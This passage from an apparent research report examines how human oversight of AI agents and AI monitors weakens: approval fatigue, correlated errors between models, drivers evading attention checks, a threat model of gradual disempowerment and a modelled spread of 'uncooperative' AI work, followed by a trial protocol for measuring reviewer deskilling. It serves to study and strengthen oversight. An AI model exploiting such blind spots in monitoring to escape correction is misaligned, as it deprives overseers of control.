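Better summaries have not solved the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people in each, of how people check an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the browser had added only two. The researchers eventually designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed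 an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could have missed a real gain in accuracy.

People sometimes check AI work before accepting it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which code reviewers took longer when they saw AI-written fixes, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them. Meta then hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them, and the delay disappeared. Reviewers presumably checked fewer fixes as a result.

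These trials measured accuracy on set tasks, often with people who were not professional supervisors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the whole field for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or on theory. Records of real use provide some of the missing evidence.

### Less care, or a better way of supervising?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. A "turn" is the work Claude does before it stops or the user interrupts.

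| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude runs without asking for approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

One reading is that people become careless, and Anthropic's August figures support it. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, have both named approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight. Some users remove the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed all actions in advance.

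Anthropic prefers another reading, in which experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene when necessary. This fits the rise in interruptions and the finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans give users more to think about than permission requests, most of which are routine. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

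However, interruptions are an ambiguous measure of care. Someone who approves every step can refuse an action at the prompt instead of interrupting, so interruptions may rise simply because the prompts are gone. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or correct it (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions per turn can also rise while interruptions per action fall. Suppose new users interrupt 5 of every 100 turns, with 10 actions per turn, and experienced users interrupt 9 of every 100 turns, with 40 actions per turn. New users then interrupt 5 times per 1,000 actions, and experienced users about 2 times.

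The February study also compares users at different levels of experience, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. The data show that experienced users still intervene, but not how many errors they catch, which would settle the question. Approving each step caught so little in Anthropic's August test that dropping it may do little harm, provided that people actually watch the work instead.

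Users can also set rules in advance instead of approving each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who were not software professionals. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. About 40% of these overreaching actions were allowed when people approved each action, about 46% when a model reviewed them, and 60% when people had set their own rules.

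The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that got through. They saw fewer prompts than people who approved every action (about 11 rather than 18), but were no stricter in answering them. Yan's participants still stopped a far larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that bad actions were common in Yan's experiment, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one.

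An agent should not simply learn its rules from what a user has approved before. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

### What supervisors need and what the law requires

Passi and Singh's "oversight fallacy" is the belief that an AI system is under control because a person is in the loop. They argue that a supervisor needs to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Companies mostly provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, because these are easier to build than a clear account of an agent's work. But a pause button is little use to a supervisor who can't tell when to press it. If something then goes wrong, the supervisor takes the blame for a failure they had little chance to prevent. Passi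 and Singh base much of this on fieldwork in one laboratory, so it is better evidence of how oversight can fail than of how often it does.

Like Bainbridge, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* warns that people lose skills they no longer practise. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article concludes that better AI can weaken oversight. The supervisor may get worse, but in the calculation above, the AI and a weakened supervisor together still missed far fewer errors than an attentive person alone. The article also relies on flight simulator studies and AI test scores, and cites no study that measured a decline in people's ability to supervise AI.

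Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables human supervisors to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Providers must also enable supervisors to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act requires only that providers make this awareness possible, although the World Economic Forum describes the provision as a duty on supervisors to stay alert.

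Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so awareness of the bias is a weak safeguard. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately, which helps only if they judge separately in practice.

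Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that the Act's claim that human oversight is effective is "asserted without evidence". Htin, a lawyer, argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws in general require someone to be present but do not ensure that the person can supervise. Htin proposes that courts treat a company as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the job around what people can do.

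### From weaker supervisors to large-scale harm

A weak supervisor in one company is a limited problem. Some researchers worry about what could happen if the same weakness spread across society. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Supervisors in many organisations come to depend on AI checks and lose the ability to work without them.
2. The checks use similar models, so they miss the same errors everywhere.
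3. Some of these errors affect the AI systems that help to build later AI systems, so the problems accumulate.
4. By the time people notice, they can no longer reverse what has happened.

The evidence for dependence is fairly good, but the evidence for lost ability is mixed. None of the trials above tested how experienced supervisors perform once the AI is taken away. In Jain and colleagues' results, the workers' unaided accuracy actually rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first round and the last, although many of them had probably worked with AI help in between. They were still judging the sentences themselves, which may have given them practice that a person who only clicks "approve" does not get.

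*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to make the same errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers read the models' internal judgements another way, the share rose slightly. They also cite an estimate that a panel of nine leading models provides about as much independent information as two.

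AI already reviews code written by AI. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) studied many such reviews but could not determine whether the AI that wrote the code and the AI that reviewed it had the same weaknesses.

People who rely on the same AI may also make more similar judgements. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a study in which four people rated a scientific paper with the help of the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have drawn the ratings together, but with only four people this could easily be chance.

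When an AI check used by many companies misses a flaw, the danger is smaller if some supervisors still check for themselves. Suppose ten companies use the same AI check, and it misses the same flaw in all ten. If each supervisor accepts 60% of all-clears without checking and misses 30% of errors when checking, each has a 28% chance of noticing the flaw, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will. If each accepts 95% of all-clears and misses 60% of errors when checking, those chances fall to 2% and 18%. The other companies benefit only if the person who notices the flaw tells them.

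The third step has much less evidence. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built a mathematical model of it. The model divides AI's work on building new AI into "cooperative" work, which helps keep later systems under control, and "uncooperative" work, which makes them harder to oversee and correct. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, and some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems. In the model, people and cooperative AI try to find and fix these problems. With EleutherAI's central estimates, about 25% of AI work ends up uncooperative, well above the 10% the group treats as high risk. In the typical run that goes wrong, the uncooperative share passes 20% when AI does ten times as much development work as people, roughly 1.4 years after the two were equal.

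These figures depend heavily on estimates that nobody can yet check. If accidents happen half as often as EleutherAI assumes, the uncooperative share stays just under 10%. The model also assumes that all misbehaviour spreads to later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today. It holds human labour fixed, so it does not show what would happen if supervisors became less able. One of its predictions has some support, because newer tests find more misbehaviour in the same AI model than older tests did. This suggests that today's tests also miss some.

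The fourth step rests almost entirely on argument. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence slowly, without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and citizens. If AI does more of that work, this need weakens, and competition pushes organisations to hand over more. This could happen even if each system followed its designers' intentions. It could also become harder to reverse, because an organisation can't easily take back work that its staff no longer know how to do. But nobody has shown that weaker oversight leads to a loss of control on this scale.

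### Could better AI monitors make up for weaker people?

One counterargument is that AI checks can improve faster than human oversight gets worse. If an AI check misses only 2% of errors, then 2% get through even if the supervisor approves everything it clears, compared with 3% for the attentive person and weaker AI check in the first example. AI checks also don't tire. In Anthropic's August test, the check blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted. In EleutherAI's model, making detection and repair three to six times more effective than assumed keeps the uncooperative share just under 10%.

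This is a good reply for errors that people can define and test for, but someone still has to find out whether the miss rate is 2% or 20%. Testers can measure that rate only on errors they know about, and if they rely on a similar AI to find those errors, they will overlook the ones that both systems miss.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution that does not require anyone to know the right answers. For example, they ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the test. It cannot reveal a shared error when both models consistently treat the same false claim as true.

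Jain and colleagues add that people will still have to say what they want from AI, because their values change and AI may not predict them correctly in new situations. So with better monitors, far fewer people might need to be able to judge an AI system's work, but some still would. A small group might be enough, as in a hospital that keeps a few doctors in practice, but its members would need to practise on work the monitor has not already sorted.

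## Designing an evaluation that covers the gap

Whether supervisors still catch errors after a year of working with an AI system depends on the supervisors as well as the system, but most AI evaluations examine only the system, and only once.

### What current evaluations measure

A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave. Both assess a model at one moment, usually without involving the people who will rely on it.

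Developers publish the results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Its topics include weapons, hacking, harmful requests, mental health, political bias, misuse of agents and honesty. None of its more than 100 headings names a test of users' reliance, their skill or human oversight over time. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, lists much the same areas. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the November card for the next version of Fable and Mythos, and the headings in that review show no such test either.

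Some of this work does involve people, in uplift studies that measure how much a model helps them. For the September card, five biologists with PhDs worked with AI specialists for up to 16 hours on protecting a crop from an engineered fungus. In a similar exercise for the November model, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. These studies don't show what the same participants could do alone after six months of a model's help.

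In Anthropic's red-teaming, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who didn't know how carried the errors forward. If long use made people worse at challenging the model, they would miss more errors, and an uplift study would not detect the change.

Developers can run studies of this kind. Anthropic ran the trial of programmers learning Trio and the test of permission prompts with 1,053 people, but published both separately from its system cards.

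Safety frameworks, in which developers say how they will manage the risks of more capable models, have a similar gap. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic's framework sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The last threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, but it covers only the danger of what the system might do and omits how relying on it affects people.

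The EU has a voluntary code that helps providers show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control over a model
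- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Loss of skill and over-reliance are not on the list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code lets them evaluate a model's "effects" as well as its capabilities. It mentions uplift studies, surveys of how models affect people, and support for outside research after release, so a provider could choose to test for deskilling under these headings. But the code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, and a habit of checking less may take months to form, so a provider could follow the code without finding out whether its model has these effects on its users.

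Incident reports also suggest that tests of the model alone are too narrow. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving AI and children. Harm coincided more often with misuse, weak governance or an unsuitable setting than with a defect in the model. The proportions are rough, because the people classifying the incidents agreed only moderately on what had failed and public reports over-represent striking cases.

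### Proposals for testing people and AI together

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposed three layers of evaluation: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. It found that most existing tests belonged to the first layer.

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) develops the middle layer in more detail. It argues that most tests look at single answers, treat all users as alike, and measure the model's output instead of its effect on a person. Such a test can classify a reply as friendly, but it can't establish whether friendly replies made someone dependent on the chatbot.

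They recommend starting with why people use a system and how they work with it. Evaluators then describe how a feature of the model could lead to a change in the user, and measure both the feature and the change. For the code reviewer, the feature might be a confident approval, and the change might be that engineers open fewer files before confirming it.

Evaluators can study these hazards with records of real use, controlled experiments or simulated users. Records are realistic and plentiful, but companies rarely share them, and they seldom establish causes. Experiments can, but they cost more and are more artificial. Users simulated by another AI model are cheap and let evaluators explore situations too dangerous for volunteers. They are of little use for measuring deskilling, because a simulated engineer has no skills that could decline from lack of practice. Even for persuasion, Anthropic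 treated one result in its September card as inconclusive, partly because the model had tried to influence simulated people rather than real ones.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that most platforms for such research support only single sessions. They call the lack of tools for following users over time a critical gap.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a working paper about AI fact-checking tools, contains the most detailed plan for measuring what people retain. Trattner separates two easily confused quantities: how much better people do now with the tool than without it, and how well they do later without it, compared with people who practised in some other way.

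In Trattner's invented example, people who practised with AI later judge 70% of new claims correctly on their own, the same as people who practised by hand. People who did not practise reach 60%. Immediately after practice, having the AI available adds 20 percentage points. The AI group has learned as much as the group that practised by hand, even though it does much better with the tool. A large drop when the tool is removed is therefore not evidence of lost skill.

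Trattner has not yet run the full protocol, and volunteer fact-checking differs from a job. But much of the design applies to a workplace.

### A protocol for the AI code reviewer

The software company from the earlier example wants to know what happens to engineers who confirm an AI reviewer's approvals. It could run a 40-week trial:

| Weeks | Engineers with the AI reviewer | Comparison group |
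|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Review by hand, with seeded defects | The same |
| 5–26 | Review with the AI | Review by hand |
| 27–30 | Review with the AI, with seeded defects | Review by hand, with the same seeded defects |
| 31–32 | Review by hand, with seeded defects | The same |
| 33–38 | Review by hand | The same |
| 39–40 | Review by hand, with seeded defects | The same |

The length of each stage is a judgement, and the company has other choices to make along the way.

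The first step is to state the human ability that safety depends on, which here is noticing a serious defect in a change that the AI has approved. A broader ability, such as understanding how the whole program fits together, matters more in an urgent repair, but experts would have to grade it, and they may disagree. A narrow ability is easier to score and to set a limit for. The company can base the release decision on the narrow ability and measure the broad one as well. Trattner advises naming the main outcome, the comparison and the smallest effect that matters before collecting any data, because a team that compares many outcomes will find some differences by chance.

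The evaluation needs a baseline measure of how well engineers find defects. Seeding defects into ordinary work shows how carefully engineers normally read. A separate set of test changes is safer and gives everyone the same defects, but engineers will know it is a test. Either way, they need new defects each time, and a harder set in week 31 would look like a loss of skill. To prevent this, half of each group can get set A first and set B later, while the other half gets B first.

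**3. Assigning engineers to work with or without the AI.** The company can randomly assign individual engineers or whole teams. Assigning individuals makes better use of a small staff, but members of a team discuss each other's code, so an engineer without the AI may hear what it found. Assigning teams reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare, so it is practical for a company with 40 teams but probably not for one with five.

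If the evaluation is meant to measure how much practice engineers lose by using the AI, the comparison group should review by hand. If the company has already decided to use AI, it may learn more by comparing two designs, such as one that shows the AI's verdict at once and one that first asks for the engineer's own view. However, that comparison would miss any harm that both designs cause.

In both cases, the main analysis should keep people in the groups they were assigned to, even if they hardly used the AI. Dropping reluctant users would mean comparing enthusiasts in the AI group with everyone in the other group.

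**4. Time for habits to form.** A fixed evaluation period is simple, and nobody can adjust it after seeing the results. Waiting until behaviour levels off suits slow habits better, but it lets the company stop at a convenient moment. One compromise is to set a minimum of 22 weeks and extend it if the average review is still getting shorter by more than an agreed amount. No study has established how long is enough. Complacency appeared within 20 minutes in the flight simulator, whereas the delays in Chicago took months to appear.

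The AI should make its usual mistakes during the evaluation. As Trattner notes, a study with an AI that is always right cannot show how people handle one that is sometimes wrong.

**5. Testing with the system.** The most direct measure is how many serious defects reach customers from each group. This count also reflects side effects elsewhere, such as programmers testing less. But serious defects are rare, and some are found only after months. Giving both groups the same set of changes to review produces results in days, though people may review more carefully than usual. The company can use this set for the main comparison and keep counting real defects in case the two results disagree.

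**6. Testing with seeded errors.** Seeding errors throughout the 22 weeks would show when a decline begins, but it would also keep engineers alert and might prevent the decline. Seeding them only at the end would not change the engineers' habits, but it would give only one measurement. Trattner's plan has a similar problem, since an intermediate test is also practice. The proposed solution is to choose at random which members of each group take the intermediate test, so that the rest show what happens without it.

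Both groups should get the same defective changes, with the AI's approval attached for the group that uses it. If the AI group catches fewer, the test after the AI is withdrawn helps show whether lost skill is part of the reason.

**7. Test after withdrawal.** Testing engineers as soon as the AI is withdrawn shows how they would perform in an outage. Trattner prefers to wait, for example 7 to 14 days, so that a brief after-effect isn't mistaken for a lasting one. But engineers who review by hand at work during those days are already regaining practice. A company mainly worried about outages should base its decision on the immediate test. One considering giving up the AI should give more weight to the later test.

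**8. Follow-up on recovery.** Engineers can keep reviewing by hand, which shows whether their ability returns through ordinary work. Or they can get the AI back but review by hand one day a week. The second option better tests a remedy the company might use, but it can't show how far engineers would recover without the AI. With enough engineers, the company can randomly assign some to each option.

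The comparison group reviews by hand for 40 weeks and gets the AI reviewer when the trial ends. Some of its members will resent the wait. The company should tell everyone at the start when they will get the AI reviewer.

### How many errors the test needs

The number of seeded errors depends on the smallest decline the company wants to detect. Suppose engineers who review by hand catch 70% and the company wants to notice if the AI group catches only 60%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (two-sided) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real decline. The number of errors per group is:

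n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.70, p₂ = 0.60 and p̄ = 0.65, the formula gives 356 errors in each group. To detect a fall half as large, to 65%, the company would need about 1,380 in each group.

The formula treats every error as a separate piece of evidence, but errors that one person reviews are not independent. A careful engineer will catch most of ten errors and a careless one will miss most of them, so ten results from one engineer carry less information than one result from each of ten engineers. To allow for this, the company multiplies the number by:

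1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of errors per engineer, and ρ measures how alike one engineer's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (all the same). If ρ is 0.1, the requirements are:

| Errors per engineer | Errors per group | Engineers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 356 |
| 5 | 499 | 100 |
| 10 | 677 | 68 |
| 20 | 1,033 | 52 |
| 40 | 1,745 | 44 |

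Showing each engineer ten errors instead of one greatly reduces the number of engineers needed, but going from 20 errors to 40 reduces it by only eight. The company needs at least 36 engineers per group however many errors each person sees. Frequent errors would also make people more alert. If the company assigns whole teams to groups, results within a team will probably be similar too, which further increases the number of engineers needed.

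Defects differ from one another, just as engineers do. If everyone sees the same ten defects, adding more engineers will not show how people handle other defects. Trattner therefore recommends simulating the planned study many times, varying both the people and the defects, instead of relying on a simple formula.

The company should also expect some engineers to drop out. If 80% are likely to finish, it needs to start with 85 engineers per group to end with about 68.

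A trial of this size can detect a 10-point decline, but finding no significant decline would not prove that the AI is harmless. To show that any fall in the catch rate is within a set margin, the company can need more data than it would to detect harm. If the true rate is 70% in both groups, ruling out a fall of more than 10 points takes about 260 errors per group, and ruling out a fall of more than 5 points takes about 1,040. Both figures assume an 80% chance of passing a system that causes no decline and a 5% chance of wrongly passing one that is exactly at the limit, and neither allows for clustering.

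### The Swedish mammography trial

Medical research has shown that very large trials of people working with AI are possible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women. The researchers randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists without AI, as is usual, or with AI support.

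Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two readers, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in reading work, ecancer reported in 2026.

This is strong evidence that screening with AI support works at least as well as the usual method. It covers the protocol's fifth step, testing with the system, far better than most software companies could.

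The trial did not measure whether using AI changed how well radiologists read without it. Radiologists read all the comparison group's scans without AI, but the trial randomly assigned women, not radiologists, so it had no group of readers who did not use AI to compare with those who did. If the same radiologists read for both groups, any harm to their unaided reading would have worsened the comparison group's results and made the AI look better. Regularly reading without AI may equally have kept them in practice, and they would lose that practice if a clinic used AI for every scan.

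A follow-up study could fill this gap at modest cost. Radiologists could read a set of old mammograms with known outcomes before they start using AI and again a year later. Radiologists at clinics that introduce AI later would be the comparison group.

### Objections to long trials

A 40-week trial may produce results for a product that no longer exists. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, then announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Engineers in the trial could have worked with three versions by the time the company tested their performance with the AI in weeks 27–30.

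Updates to the AI reviewer during the trial do not matter for many decisions, because engineers in ordinary work also get each new version as it arrives. The trial measures the effect of an AI reviewer that keeps improving, which is what the company is buying. The company can also add short tests between the long ones. For instance, a different tenth of the engineers could review by hand for two days each month. This would reveal a sudden drop after an update without testing everyone.

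Results can also carry over between similar models, as the EU code already allows for other risks. A provider can rely on earlier work for a "similarly safe or safer" model if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, the new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and no other known difference materially raises the risk. The condition about scores suits deskilling for a different reason. People may check a more accurate model less, so a better score is a reason to test again. For a code reviewer, the company should also compare how often the two versions make serious errors, what kinds they make, and how the screen presents an approval. If the new version makes half as many errors but they are harder to spot, the old results don't apply.

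It is also hard to find people who will work without AI. Staff may refuse to give it up for 40 weeks, or use it privately. A staggered rollout, in which teams get the AI in random order, avoids asking anyone to give it up permanently. Trattner describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues studied the staggered spread of AI among 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. They estimated that homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell. The students were not randomly assigned, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how their scores would have changed without AI.

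A staggered rollout provides a comparison only until the last team gets the AI, so it is unsuitable for measuring harms that take years to appear. Once every team has the AI, the company can still compare more use with less, for example five days a week with four. The difference will probably be smaller than between use and no use, so the company will need to test many more people. This comparison can show whether a weekly day without AI helps, but if both groups have already lost most of their skill, their results may be similar and give false reassurance.

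Volunteers can bias a study of AI because they may be keener or more careful than other engineers. Trattner recommends testing a professional tool on the professionals who will use it. An employer can go further and include everyone by making random assignment part of the normal rollout. People could still withhold their individual results from the study, and the employer could use ordinary records, such as time per review, to check whether those who did so worked differently.

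People who leave can distort even a well-randomised trial. In the first fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, 185 people remained in the AI group and 120 in the other, which may have exaggerated the harm from AI. Dropout can also make harm look smaller. If 80 of 100 engineers finish a trial and catch 70% of errors, but the 20 who left would have caught only 40%, the true average is 64%. The company should count everyone it assigned and report how the result changes under different assumptions about those who left.

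The obvious early markers, such as performance in the first month, are poor substitutes for the long trial. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people who used AI later averaged 0.22 fewer correct answers a minute alone than they had with it. People who had not asked for AI later scored 0.15 higher than they had earlier.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored in discs. Players with AI help averaged 27.3 of 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for players without it, but they had no reliable advantage once the help was removed. They still rated their success in the unaided game higher than the other players rated theirs. Assisted players who had done best with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of about −0.31), possibly because weaker players relied on it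 more. Whatever the reason, neither assisted scores nor confidence would have identified the people who struggled without help.

A better marker needs checking against the outcome it is supposed to predict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once an experiment has confirmed a link between a model's behaviour and its effect on people, evaluators can use that behaviour as a quick test. If engineers who open fewer files in week 8 also catch fewer defects in week 31, the company could track how many files people open after the next update. It should use this marker to decide when to run a longer test, not as a reason to skip one. The link may not hold for other engineers or the next version of the AI, and if managers reward engineers for opening files, engineers will soon open more of them whether or not they read the code.

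### Pass, restrict or stop

The company should write down its limits before it sees any results. Under the EU code, a provider that finds a risk unacceptable has to keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It then has to add safeguards and assess the risk again. The code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty, but sets no limits for lost skill or weaker oversight, so the company has to choose its own.

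For the code reviewer, the rules might look like this:

| Decision | While engineers use the AI | When the AI is off |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Clearly fewer serious defects get through than in the comparison group | The company can rule out a fall of more than 5 points in the catch rate |
| Restrict | Clearly fewer serious defects get through | The fall is larger than 5 points, or the trial cannot rule that out, but the company can cope with outages |
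| Stop | The trial does not show that fewer serious defects get through | Or the fall may exceed 5 points and the company cannot cope with outages |

The limit of 5 points is an example. A company whose code controls insulin pumps should set a lower limit than a company that makes games, and should run a larger trial to check it. The limit should also depend on how often the AI is likely to be unavailable and whether the work can wait.

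Suppose engineers with the AI let through far fewer defects than the comparison group, but catch only 60% of seeded defects after withdrawal, compared with 70%. With 68 engineers per group and ten defects each, the 90% confidence interval for the fall is about 4 to 16 points. The company can't rule out a fall of more than 5 points, so the AI reviewer does not pass. If new changes can wait until the AI is back, the company can release the AI reviewer on condition that only urgent repairs go live during an outage. A few engineers who still review by hand would check those repairs. If catch rates are level again in week 40, the company could allow more changes during an outage after engineers have spent a few weeks reviewing by hand. Otherwise, the condition should stay.

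An interval from a 2-point improvement to an 8-point fall would lead to the same decision, even though the average fall is only 3 points and not statistically significant. Otherwise a company could pass by running a trial too small to detect an effect.

An evaluation of an update should compare the new version with both the previous version and manual review, because the new version can outperform an engineer working alone and still let more defects through than the previous version.

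A company that cannot wait 40 weeks can release the AI reviewer in stages. It might start with teams whose mistakes are easy to reverse and extend the reviewer to payment systems only after the test in week 31. The code lists such gradual access among its safety measures. The company also needs a rule for stopping early. For instance, if engineers with the AI catch fewer than half of the seeded defects in week 27, the company could suspend the rollout to new teams and find out why, without waiting for the final analysis.

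## Choosing safeguards and monitoring them in service

An evaluation like the 40-week trial can show which human ability has declined. The choice of safeguard depends on that result, because a measure that helps a tired reviewer may do nothing for one who has lost the skill.

| What the tests found | Safeguard to try first |
|---|---|
| People use the system for tasks or in places it handles badly | Limits on where it runs |
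| They stop watching when errors are rare | Attention monitoring |
| They accept wrong advice even in their first session | Asking for their own judgement before showing the AI's |
| They do worse without the system, even with a good reason to concentrate | Scheduled work without AI |
| They catch fewer errors late in a session than early on | Rotation of reviewers |

People adapt to safeguards as they adapt to systems, so a safeguard that works at first may stop working after a few weeks.

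### Limits on where the system runs

A carmaker can restrict driver assistance to motorways, and a company can keep an AI agent out of its payment system. Such limits work even when nobody is paying attention. The evidence for them comes mainly from crash investigations, such as the one into the speeding hands-free car in Philadelphia, and these can't show how many crashes a limit would prevent.

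Limiting where a system can be used means losing its benefits wherever it is switched off. A limit can also make the remaining work duller. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, whose study of Tesla drivers is described below, point out that most driver assistance is built for motorways, the easiest roads for both people and machines. Drivers there have little to do and tend to do other things. A company that restricts an AI system to the tasks it does best should therefore expect people to check its work on those tasks less.

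### Attention monitoring

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed evidence on how people adapt to a safeguard. They lent Tesla Model 3 cars to 14 people who had never used a system like Autopilot and recorded them for a month, including 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The car sensed whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If the driver wasn't, it showed a flashing message, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

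| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond before the reminders became unpleasant. Long lapses became rarer, but short ones became more common. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and the share spent looking away from the road rose by 9. Multiplying the number of reminders by their average length gives a total of about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth.

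Drivers ended 126 of the 3,858 reminders by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which funded the analysis, said that if drivers are trained to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do that (IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*).

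The study had no comparison group without reminders, so it can't show how much worse the drivers would have behaved without them. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour only around the reminders, not over whole trips. But the findings are consistent with those of a related IIHS study of a Volvo system, which followed 29 volunteers over four weeks, according to Electronics360. Drivers in that study were much more likely to use a phone or eat with the system on than when driving unassisted, and some did so more as the weeks went by.

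Monitoring also annoys some drivers. In 52% of the first-stage cases that the researchers could code, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so many reminders probably seemed pointless. Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* reports on an IIHS survey of Autopilot and Super Cruise owners. A slim majority of those who had been locked out found it irritating, but once someone had explained the purpose of lockouts, most owners thought they would feel safer with them. This suggests that drivers may accept lockouts, though drivers who feel safer may also take more risk.

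Mueller and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, starting reminders earlier and escalating them faster for drivers who keep triggering them. Someone using AI at work can tick a box that says "I have checked this" without checking, just as a driver can nudge the wheel without watching the road. It is better to monitor something that checking requires, such as whether the pharmacist opened the doctor's letter, although people can open a letter without reading it.

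### The person's judgement first

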